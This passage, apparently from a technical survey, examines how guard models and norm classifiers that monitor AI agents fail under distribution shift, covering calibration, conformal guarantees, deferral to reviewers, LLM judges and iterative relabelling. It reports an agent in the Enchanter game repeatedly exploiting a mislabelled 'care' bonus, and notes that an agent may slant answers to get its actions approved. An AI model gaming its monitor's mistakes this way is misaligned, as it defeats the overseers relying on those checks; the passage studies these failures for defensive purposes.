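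Their most quoted example is WildGuard, a guard model that reached an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts with a calibration error of 34.9 points. By the standard formula, at least 21 of those points must come from underconfident verdicts. With that F1, at most 13.4% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. A system that sent WildGuard's doubtful cases to a person would have wasted a lot of that person's time reviewing correct verdicts.

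Recent guards have the same trouble with new kinds of input. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public guards on agent records and on two benchmarks with custom policies, and every guard had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of these. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, and finds that Qwen3Guard gives considerably more of them than its strong classification results would suggest. The best-calibrated model in that comparison, LLaDA-Guard, had an average calibration error of 8.75 points. It reverses the usual approach by scoring how well the text fits each label.

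The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the outputs $z_k$ by one constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes every verdict less confident. The developer has to fit the constant on labelled examples, and one that suits chats may be wrong for tool calls. When there are two labels, temperature scaling also leaves the verdicts in the same order of confidence, so a wrong verdict that was more confident than a correct one stays more confident.

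A model's confidence can stay much the same while its predictions get much worse. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) studies a safety predictor for a camera-guided controller. Darkness, blur and similar disturbances cut the predictor's AUROC from 94% to between 68% and 77%. Its highest probability and two related measures barely separated the disturbed images from normal ones, with an average AUROC of at most 54%. With the Yelp reviews, by contrast, the classifier's continued confidence was justified.

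Pham and colleagues address the problem in training. They took 1,000 safety cases and presented each in several formats, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record. For each version, the training compares the model's confidence with the average probability it assigns to the correct label in the other formats, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Averaged over the three unfamiliar benchmarks, the calibration error of a 0.6-billion-parameter guard fell by 35 points. The guard's F1 also rose by 45 points, so much of the better calibration may reflect that it was right more often.

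### Predicting the mistakes

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to predict a guard's errors directly. They gave a second model, GPT-5.4, the input, the guard's verdict and ten worked examples, and asked it whether the verdict was right. They tested this on 13 datasets of harmful prompts, hidden instructions and harmless text, taking the worked examples only from datasets other than the one under test.

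| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Best accuracy at predicting whether the guard is right |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% |

On average, the second model clearly does better than always assuming that the guard is right, which would score exactly the guard's accuracy. For Qwen3Guard, though, the version with the best average beat that baseline on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

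When there are only two labels, predicting whether a verdict is wrong amounts to classifying the situation again, because anyone who knows the verdict and whether it is wrong also knows the right label. If a program reversed the guard's verdict whenever GPT-5.4 called it a mistake, the resulting guard would be 79% to 84% accurate. If the original guard fails because the text omits who owns the money, the error predictor will fail too.

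A graded prediction, unlike a second classifier, can pick out the cases where no verdict deserves trust. Faulkner and colleagues ranked the guards' verdicts by their predicted chance of being right and kept only the top of the list. With the best rankings, they could keep between 37.5% and 52% of the verdicts at an error rate of 15% among those kept. Someone would then have to check 480 to 625 of every 1,000 verdicts, and 56 to 78 mistakes would remain among the rest. An operator without labels from the new setting would also have to guess where to cut the list.

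### A guarantee, and how the agent breaks it

Conformal prediction promises more than a good ranking. It turns any classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, however bad the classifier is. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to decide when a backup controller should take over from a robot that might spill a bottle. For a norm classifier and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, it would work like this:

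1. People label $n$ of the agent's commands.
2. For each one, the program computes how badly the right label fits, for instance $s(x,y) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$.
3. It sorts these values and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom, called $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new command, it keeps every label with $s(x,y) \le \hat{q}$.

With 99 labelled commands and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat{q}$ is the 90th value. Suppose it is 0.7. The program then keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.3. A command that the classifier calls acceptable with 90% probability keeps one label and goes ahead. A command at 60% keeps both, and a person has to decide. The guarantee is

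$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set of labels that remain and $Y$ is the right one.

The guarantee is an average over all commands, so it may not hold for the harmful ones. If 3% of commands are harmful, a system can label all of them "acceptable" and still meet a 90% guarantee. The robot study avoids this by calibrating only on unsafe examples, so its guarantee applies to the share of unsafe actions the system catches.

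A norm classifier could do the same, but with many false alarms. If the ETHICS classifier's scores in the games again follow two bell curves of equal width, it would have to flag about 67% of the acceptable commands to catch 90% of the harmful ones.

The larger problem is that the guarantee requires the labelled commands and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they would be just as likely in any other order. Commands from the same agent in the same games would roughly meet this condition. A learning agent breaks it because what the agent does next depends on the verdicts so far. In the earlier example with one missed harm among 100 acts, the label set could be right for 99 of those acts before training but for only about 3% of what the agent does afterwards.

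Statisticians have a repair for a change in the inputs. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the program gives more weight to the labelled examples that are more likely under the new conditions. The weight is the ratio of the new probability to the old one:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) points out that the original version assumes this ratio is known. For an agent's whole trajectory, the ratio is hard to use even when the agent's probabilities are available. If a new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 steps, the trajectory gets a weight of about 13,800, and a handful of examples dominate the calculation. If the old policy never tried a command, there is no labelled example of it to weight.

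Later work covers data that depend on earlier data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) treats the case where a model's training data determine which inputs it is tested on next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends this to an agent that chooses new data points one after another. Both assume that a given input always has the same right label, but the right label for "I take money." depends on who owns the money, which the text leaves out. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that the quantities these methods need are hard to compute, particularly for high-dimensional inputs, which has limited their use in practice.

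### What it costs to ask someone

Deferral passes a doubtful query to a person or a stronger model. Whether it is worth doing depends on three costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful, $M$ the cost of letting a harmful action through, $B$ the cost of blocking an acceptable one, and $R$ the cost of a review. Passing the action costs $pM$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)B$, so a review pays off when

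$$R < \min\big(pM,\ (1-p)B\big).$$

Suppose a missed harm wastes 100 minutes of somebody's work, a wrongly blocked action wastes 5 and a review takes 1. To minimize the average time lost, the program should allow actions whose probability of harm is below 1%, block those above 80% and send the rest to a reviewer. This rule needs calibrated probabilities. If the classifier assigns 0.5% to actions that are harmful 5% of the time, the program allows them all and loses an average of 5 minutes on each, when a review would have taken 1.

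In this example, an agent performs 1,000 steps, 30 of them harmful, and each review takes one minute. The three middle rows use the ETHICS classifier's performance in the games and the same bell curves as before.

| What triggers a review | Reviews | Reviewer's time | Harmful steps the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of steps | 10 | 10 minutes | 0 or 1 |
| The classifier's threshold from the games | 107 | 1 h 47 min | 10 |
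| A lower threshold that catches half the harm | 208 | 3 h 28 min | 15 |
| A threshold that catches 90% of the harm | 676 | 11 h 16 min | 27 |
| A novelty detector that flags 98.4% of everything | 984 | 16 h 24 min | 29 or 30 |

Reviewing the 107 flagged steps, instead of blocking them all, lets 97 acceptable actions proceed, but it doesn't catch the 20 harmful ones that the classifier passed. To find those, a person also has to review steps the classifier passed, which sharply increases the workload. If the agent takes a step every ten seconds, one reviewer can keep up only if no more than one step in six needs attention. The reviewer will also make mistakes. When a deciding fact is missing, asking the agent for it may take less effort than asking a person to guess.

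A stronger model can take over part of this work. Yang's AgentTrust study compared hand-written rules with general language models as judges of shell commands, database queries and similar actions. Each action needs one of four verdicts: allow, warn, send to a person, or block. The rules got 95.4% right on 630 actions of the kind they were written for, but 48.1% on 189 held-out actions of a different kind. In the held-out set, they allowed or only warned about roughly 53% of the dangerous actions and flagged 22% of the acceptable ones. Yang then wrote more rules while looking at similar cases, but the score rose to only 56.1%.

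Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same 189 actions. In Yang's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 75.7%, though he writes in places that all four judges reached the higher range. The set is small, but a second annotator who relabelled it without seeing the original labels agreed well with them.

A confidence gate lets the judge change the rules' "allow" to a stricter verdict only when the judge's reported confidence is above a threshold. On the 630 familiar actions, the rules combined with a gated Sonnet 4.6 were right 98.3% of the time, with no more false alarms than the rules alone. But the threshold has to differ between providers. On its own, GPT-5.5 flagged 19.7% of the acceptable actions in that set, compared with 1.1% for Sonnet, so it needs a stricter gate. Yang set the thresholds by hand and lists this as a limitation.

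On the unfamiliar actions, the gated combination reached only about 78% because it still included the rules' false alarms. The judge alone did better. An operator therefore still has to know whether the agent's actions are familiar before choosing how to combine the rules and the judge.

Relying on the judge also requires many calls. In a simulation based on recorded verdicts, the system consulted the judge for 50% of actions at first and 44% after it had turned some of the judge's verdicts into new rules. At the lower rate, an agent that takes 1,000 steps would still need about 440 calls.

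The study's most encouraging result came from comparing two models' verdicts. On the 98 actions that depend on intent, a single judge's verdicts were right 70% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 agreed on 62% of these actions, and their shared verdicts were right 97% of the time. That is far better than the ensemble of five guards did, probably because the two judges differ in more than their starting points. However, both judges come from the same company, and 98 actions are too few to reveal a rare mistake that they share. A person would still have to judge the 38% of actions on which they disagreed.

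## Does training on the agent's own states close the gap?

When a reviewer judges a doubtful action, the verdict can also become a training example. This suggests the most direct remedy for distribution shift, which is to train the classifier on the situations that the agent actually produces. One batch of labels is not enough, because the agent's behaviour changes whenever the classifier does. The procedure therefore runs as a loop:

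1. Run the agent with the current classifier, and record the states it visits and the commands it considers there.
2. Have people or a language model judge a selection of them.
3. Add the new judgments to all the earlier ones and retrain the classifier.
4. Let the agent learn under the new classifier, and start again.

A single round of labelling has worked well for BERT on the science-fiction summaries and for AgentDoG on agent records. But no published study appears to have run several rounds with a norm classifier, so the evidence for the full loop is indirect.

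### A loop from a racing game

The loop comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It solves the problem of a program reaching situations that the expert never demonstrated. In a racing game, for example, a person who demonstrates good driving stays in the middle of the track, so a program that copies the person never learns what to do at the edge. When a small error takes the program there, it makes more errors.

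If the program disagrees with the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the states the *expert* visits, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ more mistakes than the expert over $T$ steps. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 extra mistakes, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of steps would give 0.1.

DAgger works like this:

1. The expert drives, and the program learns a policy from the recorded states and actions.
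2. The program drives. For every state it reaches, the expert states what the right action would have been.
3. The new examples join the old ones, and the program learns a new policy from all of them.
4. After $N$ rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If $N$ grows roughly in proportion to $T$, at least one of these policies has an error rate of at most $\epsilon_N + O(1/T)$ on the states it visits, where $\epsilon_N$ is the average error, over all rounds, of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Its number of disagreements with the expert then grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

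Ross and colleagues tested this approach, called DAgger, on a floating track in a kart-racing game, adding about 1,000 new examples per round. Copying more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all the same. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, a program that copied an expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped in time and never showed how to get free. Programs trained with DAgger learned how to get free after getting stuck in earlier rounds.

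The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program's previous guess is only a small part of its next input. Accuracy there rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. DAgger therefore helps most when a program's choices strongly affect what it encounters next, as when an agent explores a game or an office network.

### What carries over to a norm classifier

In DAgger, the model that learns is also the one that acts. A norm classifier only judges, and a separate agent acts. This doesn't break the main argument, because the proof allows the states to change from round to round in any way at all. Let $h_i$ be the classifier in round $i$ and $d_i$ the distribution of acts that its agent produces. If the learning method meets the proof's conditions, then

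$$\min_i \mathbb{E}_{d_i}\big[\ell(h_i)\big] \;\le\; \min_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{d_i}\big[\ell(h)\big] + \gamma_N,$$

where $\ell$ measures disagreement with the human judge and $\gamma_N$ shrinks towards zero as the rounds add up. So in at least one round, the classifier did nearly as well on its own agent's acts as the best single classifier would have done on average over all rounds.

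This result applies only if the developer freezes the classifier and the agent together. With DAgger, freezing the policy also freezes the behaviour, but a game-playing agent that keeps learning from reward soon produces a new distribution, which the result doesn't cover. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss function, or another learning method with an equivalent guarantee. The linear model that steered the kart meets this requirement, but a neural network like RoBERTa generally doesn't. The right-hand side also stays high if the input lacks the deciding fact, as with "I take money."

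The link between errors and harm in imitation learning does not carry over to social norms either. In imitation learning, the harm an error does depends on how quickly the expert could recover from it. The kart-racing game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but an agent that emails everyone's salary to all staff cannot undo the disclosure.

The labels are also less informative than an expert driver's. The driver gives one steering angle per state, which specifies what the program should do. A verdict on "take money" gives no information about "push merchant", so if the agent considers ten commands in a scene, labeling them all takes ten judgments.

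### Training on some games, testing on others

The nearest thing to a test with moral labels uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and picks one of several listed actions. Annotations mark the actions that involve deception, stealing, killing and so on. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a separate classifier for each of these attributes on scenes from the training games and tested the classifiers on ten other games.

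This is a much milder shift than the one from ETHICS to adventure games. The new games have different plots and characters, but the format is the same, the classifier still reads the scene along with the action, and the annotators worked from the same definitions. "Stealing" therefore means the same thing in training and in testing, and little but the subject matter changes. (The share of bad acts changes too, but only because Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately trained on equal numbers of good and bad examples.)

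The last three columns below show violations relative to an agent that picks at random, which scores 100. The share of flags that are correct is calculated from the published recall and F1.

| Attribute | Accuracy | Bad acts caught | Flags that are right | Agent that seeks reward | Agent that follows the classifier | Agent that follows the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95.1% | 96.3% | 45% | 180 | 62 | 43 |
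| Deception | 90.6% | 85.3% | 29% | 142 | 65 | 34 |
| Non-physical harm | 87.1% | 82.2% | 12% | 185 | 59 | 16 |
| Killing | 92.5% | 94.2% | 11% | 162 | 50 | 30 |
| Manipulation | 90.0% | 94.3% | 9% | 167 | 76 | 30 |
| Trespassing | 93.5% | 96.6% | 7% | 197 | 83 | 44 |
| Stealing | 91.6% | 97.6% | 6% | 134 | 71 | 43 |
| Fairness | 67.0% | 66.7% | 1% | 172 | 90 | 23 |

(Another table in the paper gives 91 instead of 62 for physical harm.)

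In games they were not trained on, the classifiers catch between 82% and 98% of each kind of violation except unfairness, and wrongly flag roughly 5% to 13% of the other actions. With a similar rate of false flags, the ETHICS classifier caught somewhere between 18% and 55% of harmful commands in the adventure games. Not all of this improvement comes from training on games, though, because the ETHICS classifier was given only the commands, without the scene.

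The fairness classifier does worst in the new games. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples, but stealing, trespassing and spying are about as rare in the test games, and the classifiers for them catch around 97% of cases. Unfair treatment may be harder to recognise because it depends on what each person deserves. The published scores don't cover unseen scenes from the training games, so we can't tell whether the fairness classifier lost accuracy in the new games or was never accurate.

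### What this does for the agent

Mujtaba and colleagues used the classifiers to steer agents that had already learned to play for points. They mixed two sets of probabilities,

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{game}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a),$$

where $P_{\text{game}}$ favours actions that earn points and $P_{\text{attribute}}$ favours actions with a low score for one kind of violation. The table's "agent that follows the classifier" has $\alpha = 1$, so it ignores points altogether. It earns 11.9% of them, about the same as the random agent.

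The random agent, which scores 100, is therefore the right baseline. Relative to it, following the classifier achieves 71% of the oracle's reduction for killing, 31% for trespassing and 13% for fairness. The trespassing figure is surprisingly low for a classifier that catches 96.6% of cases. But the agent chooses actions at random, with odds that depend on the scores of all the options in a scene, so the gaps between scores matter, and recall doesn't measure them.

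With $\alpha = 0.5$, total violations fell from 162 to 100, which is only down to the level of random play, and the points the agent earned fell from 29.7% to 15.6%. An older agent that had such classifiers beside it *during* training had 106 violations and still earned 27.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the new agents, because each of them tries to avoid only one kind of violation.

### Who judges the states

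The MACHIAVELLI classifiers depended on a lot of human labelling. Mujtaba and colleagues dropped every training record on which the crowdworkers reached no consensus, and they report no agreement figures. The workers who judged moments from the adventure games agreed with each other only modestly.

Better labels take more time. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that evaluate computer-using agents, six graduate students first tried the software. Three of them then judged each record independently and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The whole process took about 800 hours.

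Labelling with a language model is much cheaper. In *Patronus*, a TU Delft thesis, Sagar used the language model Qwen3-14B to relabel the annotated moments in the Jiminy Cricket adventure games. The new labels follow moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with an opposite vice. The model labelled each moment three times, and a majority vote determined the final labels.

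The three runs agreed closely. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, ranged from 0.85 for harm to 0.995 for sanctity. The formula is

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $\pi$ is how often the label applies. For a very rare label, $p_e$ is close to zero and runs that almost never use the label get an AC1 close to 1. In the five games that Sagar analysed, sanctity accounted for 1 of 767 labels. Harm made up 63.5% of them and had the lowest agreement.

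A model can also make the same mistake three times, so AC1 is weak evidence of accuracy. Sagar checked 150 of the labels himself and fully agreed with 106 (71%). He found 15 partly wrong and 29 (19%) completely wrong. He could see the model's answer as he judged it, which tends to increase agreement, and no one else checked the labels.

### Choosing what to ask

Most of an agent's steps are too ordinary to be worth labelling, whoever labels them. Active learning lets the program select which examples to send for labelling. Its simplest form, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples on which the current model is least confident, for instance those on which several copies of the classifier disagree. This works well for refining a decision boundary that is already roughly right. It does not find harmful acts that every copy confidently classifies as acceptable, which are the ones a learning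 agent can exploit.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, go further and generate the examples. Their method, ReQueST, asks people about behaviour that the agent has not yet tried:

1. A generator learns from earlier exploration how situations follow from one another.
2. The program searches for imagined sequences of behaviour $\tau$ that maximise $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$, where $J$ measures how useful a judgment would be, $p$ is how realistic the generator considers the sequence, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.
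3. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The program retrains its reward model on all the labels and repeats the process.
5. Once the person is satisfied, an agent plans its actions with the finished reward model.

The program uses four versions of $J$ to find behaviour on which copies of the reward model disagree, behaviour with the highest predicted reward, behaviour with the lowest, and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. The highest-reward queries are particularly relevant here because they reveal bad behaviour that the model overrates before an agent can exploit it. The equivalent for a norm classifier would be to search for high-reward acts among those it passes.

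Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a simple navigation task and a car-racing game, using a program in place of a human labeller. In the navigation task, the agent trained far from a trap and then had to start right next to it. ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. When the labels covered only states that an agent had visited, the reward model detected none of the unsafe states, and the agent failed 75% of the time.

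The new situations were not entirely new to the generator, however. In the digit task, it had been trained on pictures of the digits missing from the labelled examples. In the navigation task, the researchers wrote the rules of movement, and the program could query any position on the map. When the test environment was the same as the training one, ReQueST did no better than labelling real visits, and sometimes did worse. It helps with situations the agent has yet to reach, but it depends on a generator that can already produce them.

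Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to train the generator, and judging imagined behaviour took another 10 hours. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. However, the agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three.

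None of these experiments involved moral text. A language model could write imaginary scenes and commands for people to judge, but they would need more than a glance, because they can't see a theft in a scene the way they can see a cliff edge.

### What a round of labels costs

*Look Before You Leap* (2021), a study in which people watched over simulated robots, estimates the human time needed for labelling by multiplying the time per label by the number of labels. The only danger was an obstacle, which people could spot in about 0.1 seconds, so three to five hours of labelling were enough.

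A moral judgment takes longer. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a scene and a command, and three people judge each one, so each label takes a minute of work. At the rates assumed earlier for the ETHICS classifier in the games, 30 of every 1,000 commands are harmful, and the classifier misses 20 of them. People would have to judge about 4,500 of the commands it passes to find 100 harmful ones, which would take 74 hours.

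Finding misses takes more labelling as the classifier improves. If it caught 90% of harmful commands with the same rate of false flags, only 3 misses would remain among the 876 commands it passes. Finding 100 misses would then take about 29,000 labels, or nearly 490 hours. Each further round would therefore need more labels than the last to produce the same number of useful corrections, unless active learning can pick out the likely misses. If the agent has already carried out those commands, the 100 harms will have happened before anybody labels them.

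A person can prevent this by watching live. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person spent 4.5 hours watching an agent learn slowed-down Atari games and blocking its catastrophic actions. A classifier trained on those decisions then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The method needs many examples of attempted harm, and an agent that quickly learns to avoid harm doesn't provide them. *Look Before You Leap* therefore hid the penalties for hitting obstacles from its agent during this phase, so that it wouldn't learn to avoid them. An office agent that takes one step every ten seconds would complete only 1,620 steps in 4.5 hours. If 3% of them were harmful, the classifier would have about 49 harmful examples to learn from.

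Live blocking also can't supply labels for states that the agent reaches only later, once it has more skill or a new tool. Sometimes the classifier can generalise from near misses, as when an agent walks close to a cliff edge. But Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks have no near misses. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go. Sending the newsletter with everyone's salary is similar.

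### When the labeller is wrong

Using a language model as the labeller removes most of the cost, but the classifier then also learns the model's mistakes. Suppose the model's labels are right 80% of the time, and a classifier trained on them agrees with the model 95% of the time. With two possible labels, the classifier's true accuracy is between 75% and 85%. More rounds can raise the agreement to 100%, but the accuracy is then exactly 80%. DAgger's guarantee has the same limit because it measures error only as disagreement with the expert, which here is the language model.

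In one case in Sagar's thesis, such a mistake earned an agent a bonus. In *Enchanter*, the game stops a player who tries to enter a dangerous area and prints a warning, for example about quicksand. Qwen3-14B consistently labelled these moments as "care", although the player had shown none. Sagar's agents get a bonus for virtue and a penalty for vice, and he used the labels directly, without a classifier. For the agent with politically moderate weights, a false "care" label adds 2.37 to an action's Q-value, which makes the agent about 11 times as likely to choose it.

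That agent triggered the warnings repeatedly. Its average care score was 2.65 over the five games but 0.0025 without *Enchanter*. The agents' lower vice scores did not depend on *Enchanter*. In the other four games, an agent with equal weights for all five foundations accumulated 0.02 points of vice per percentage point of progress, compared with 0.06 without moral guidance and 0.07 with the ETHICS classifier. However, the same labels both guided Sagar's agents and produced these scores, so mistakes in the labels would not show up as harm.

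A random check of 150 labels can estimate how many are wrong, but it may include few or none of the mistakes an agent has learned to exploit. Sagar traced the jump in care to the warnings only when he read the agents' logs. People who have time to check only a few labels should include those for the acts the trained agent repeats most often.

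## What helps when no new labels are available?

Labelling an agent's own states can take hundreds of hours, and a developer who moves the agent to a new game or office system has to start again. Other remedies need no labels from the new environment. The developer can change what the classifier reads by translating commands into ordinary sentences, adding missing facts or condensing long records. The developer can also replace the classifier with a general language model and give it the norms in writing.

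### Turning commands into sentences

A translator is a program that takes the agent's situation and its command and writes a sentence like those in the training judgments. Take the attempt to "get glasses" from the blind guard in *Ballyhoo*:

| Version | Text the classifier reads | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare command | "get glasses" | The verb and the object | Who acts, and whose glasses they are |
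| Fixed template | "I get glasses." | The same, in the first person | Whose glasses they are |
| Description by a language model | "I tried to take the dark glasses off a blind guard's face." | The owner, his blindness, and that the attempt failed | Why the agent wants them, and anything else the translator left out |

Hendrycks and colleagues used the fixed template, which corrects little more than the grammar. The full description reads like an ETHICS scenario, so it reduces the input shift. It also includes a fact from the scene that the classifier needs. GALAD similarly gives Delphi the scene along with the command.

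However, the translator now selects which facts count as morally relevant. The classifier's score changes from $f(a)$ to $f(T(c,a))$, where $T$ is the translator, $c$ the context and $a$ the action. If $T$ produces the same sentence for two situations, the classifier gives them the same score. Both "I reached for a pair of sunglasses" and "I tried to rob a disabled man" are true of the scene in *Ballyhoo*, but the classifier will probably accept the first and reject the second.

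Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful acts when the sentence includes the deciding fact and 20% when it doesn't. If the translator includes the fact 70% of the time, the detection rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. A better classifier can't make up for most of the 21-point drop from 90%.

Translators can also invent facts, as the crowdworkers for the small TextWorld games may have done. Earlier examples assumed that 30 of every 1,000 commands are harmful. If a language model adds a sinister detail to 5% of the 970 harmless ones, it can cause up to 49 false flags, more than the number of harmful commands.

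Even a translator that gets every fact right has to choose a point of view, and that choice can change the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum without changing the underlying conflict. The verdicts of four language models were fairly stable under superficial edits but changed a good deal with the point of view. "I took the glasses" and "the agent took the glasses" may therefore get different verdicts, though point of view probably matters less for a plain theft than for a quarrel with two sides. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that emotionally charged but morally irrelevant details bias models' moral judgments, and a translator that writes vivid scenes will add many such details.

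A developer can make the choice of facts explicit instead. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a "moral shield", a filter that blocks actions that conflict with the agent's obligations. A labelling function assigns facts to each state, such as "the guard is blind" and "the glasses belong to the guard", and fixed rules determine which of these facts count as reasons. Anyone can inspect the list of facts, but the shield does not account for facts missing from it.

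No translation is needed if the environment already uses the language of the training data. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) rewrote 50 ETHICS sentences by hand as actions that an agent could choose, such as "Stomp on the vegetables in your vegetable patch." Many include a reason ("because he pulled a calf muscle and is resting"), which an agent's command almost never does. Writing the actions by hand is convenient for studying learning, but it isn't an option for an agent that writes its own commands.

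### Asking for the missing fact

A translator can only use facts it has. If nothing in its input says who owns the money, somebody has to ask. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a model to ask the question whose answer would most change Delphi's verdict. Training works like this:

1. A question model, which has learned from crowdworkers' questions about several thousand situations, reads a situation and asks something about it.
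2. An answer model imagines two answers, one that strengthens the usual verdict and one that weakens it.
3. Another model merges each answer with the situation into a single sentence.
4. Delphi gives each sentence probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good".
5. The question earns a reward that grows with the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and reinforcement learning makes questions with high rewards more likely.

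The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_w \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_s \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_w + P_s),$$

where $P_w$ and $P_s$ are Delphi's probabilities after the weakening and the strengthening answer, and KL is the KL divergence. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the situation is offering someone a cup of coffee. "Who did you offer it to?" might get the answers "a toddler" and "a colleague". If Delphi's probabilities for bad, ok and good are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for the toddler and 0, 0.2 and 0.8 for the colleague, the reward for that question is 0.86. "When did you offer it?" might only shift the probabilities from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.05, 0.3 and 0.65, for a reward of 0.007.

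Pyatkin and colleagues tested the questions on 500 situations. Crowdworkers first judged each situation, then considered whether they could imagine one answer that would support their judgment and another that would reverse it. The last column shows how often an imagined answer reversed Delphi's verdict.

| Source of the question | Workers can think of both answers | Answers that reverse Delphi's verdict |
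|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 44% | 25% |
| Always a "why" question | 37% | 22% |
| The question model without reinforcement learning | 34% | 21% |
| Up to 14 questions, keeping the one with the highest reward | 35% | 33% |

Reinforcement learning helps, but a plain "why" question comes fairly close. In the last row, picking the question with the highest reward changes Delphi's verdict most often, yet people find these questions hardly more useful than the untrained model's. This is a reason to be cautious about using Delphi as the measure.

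The reward also treats both answers as equally likely. If only 3% of cups went to toddlers, the same formula with those weights would put the expected information in the answer at 0.17 instead of 0.86. A question about an unlikely possibility can therefore get a high reward, and an agent that pauses to ask many such questions gets little done.

The situations in these tests came from datasets, and in ordinary use a person types the answers. For an agent, a program could look up some of them, such as who owns an account. The agent is a poor source because it may gain from an answer that gets its action approved. Pyatkin and colleagues limit the exchange to three questions because the merged sentences, which a translation model writes, deteriorate after that.

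Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, skip the question and generate the circumstances directly. For example, setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less so "to get revenge". They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on examples from GPT-3, then repeatedly on its own best output, selected by a second model. The resulting collection covers 115,000 actions, and people rated 85.9% of the circumstances in a sample as valid.

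The final model scores 86% for validity against GPT-4's 77%, but that score comes from the same kind of critic that selected the model's training examples. People judged 71% of the model's first suggestions valid, compared with 56% for GPT-3. The method also generates circumstances that might apply, without establishing which ones do. An agent's supervisor could use them as a checklist of facts to look up, but adding one to the description of an act without checking it would be a serious mistake.

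Newer tests check whether general models notice missing facts on their own. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) has models pick out the morally relevant features of a scenario from unfiltered information and identify what else they would need to know. It argues that a model that always gives a verdict can do well on ordinary benchmarks and still fail in practice. *MoReBench* (2025) gives models credit for stating their assumptions and naming the circumstances that would change their conclusion. Either test could help a developer choose a translator.

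Asking questions helps when missing information makes a shift look like concept shift. For example, once somebody finds out whose money the agent is taking, the judgments in the training data may well hold in the agent's environment too.

### Condensing a long record

Sometimes the record already contains the deciding fact, but it is hard to find among hundreds of harmless lines. In an example from *DRAFT* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for help with a grandfather's blood-pressure pills. A tool lists a bottle on the table labeled "blood pressure", but the bottle's description adds that it is mislabeled and holds diabetes pills. The agent sends the user to the table. A model with ordinary fine-tuning judged this record safe.

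A written summary could lose the same detail. DRAFT therefore condenses the record into a short list of vectors that never become words:

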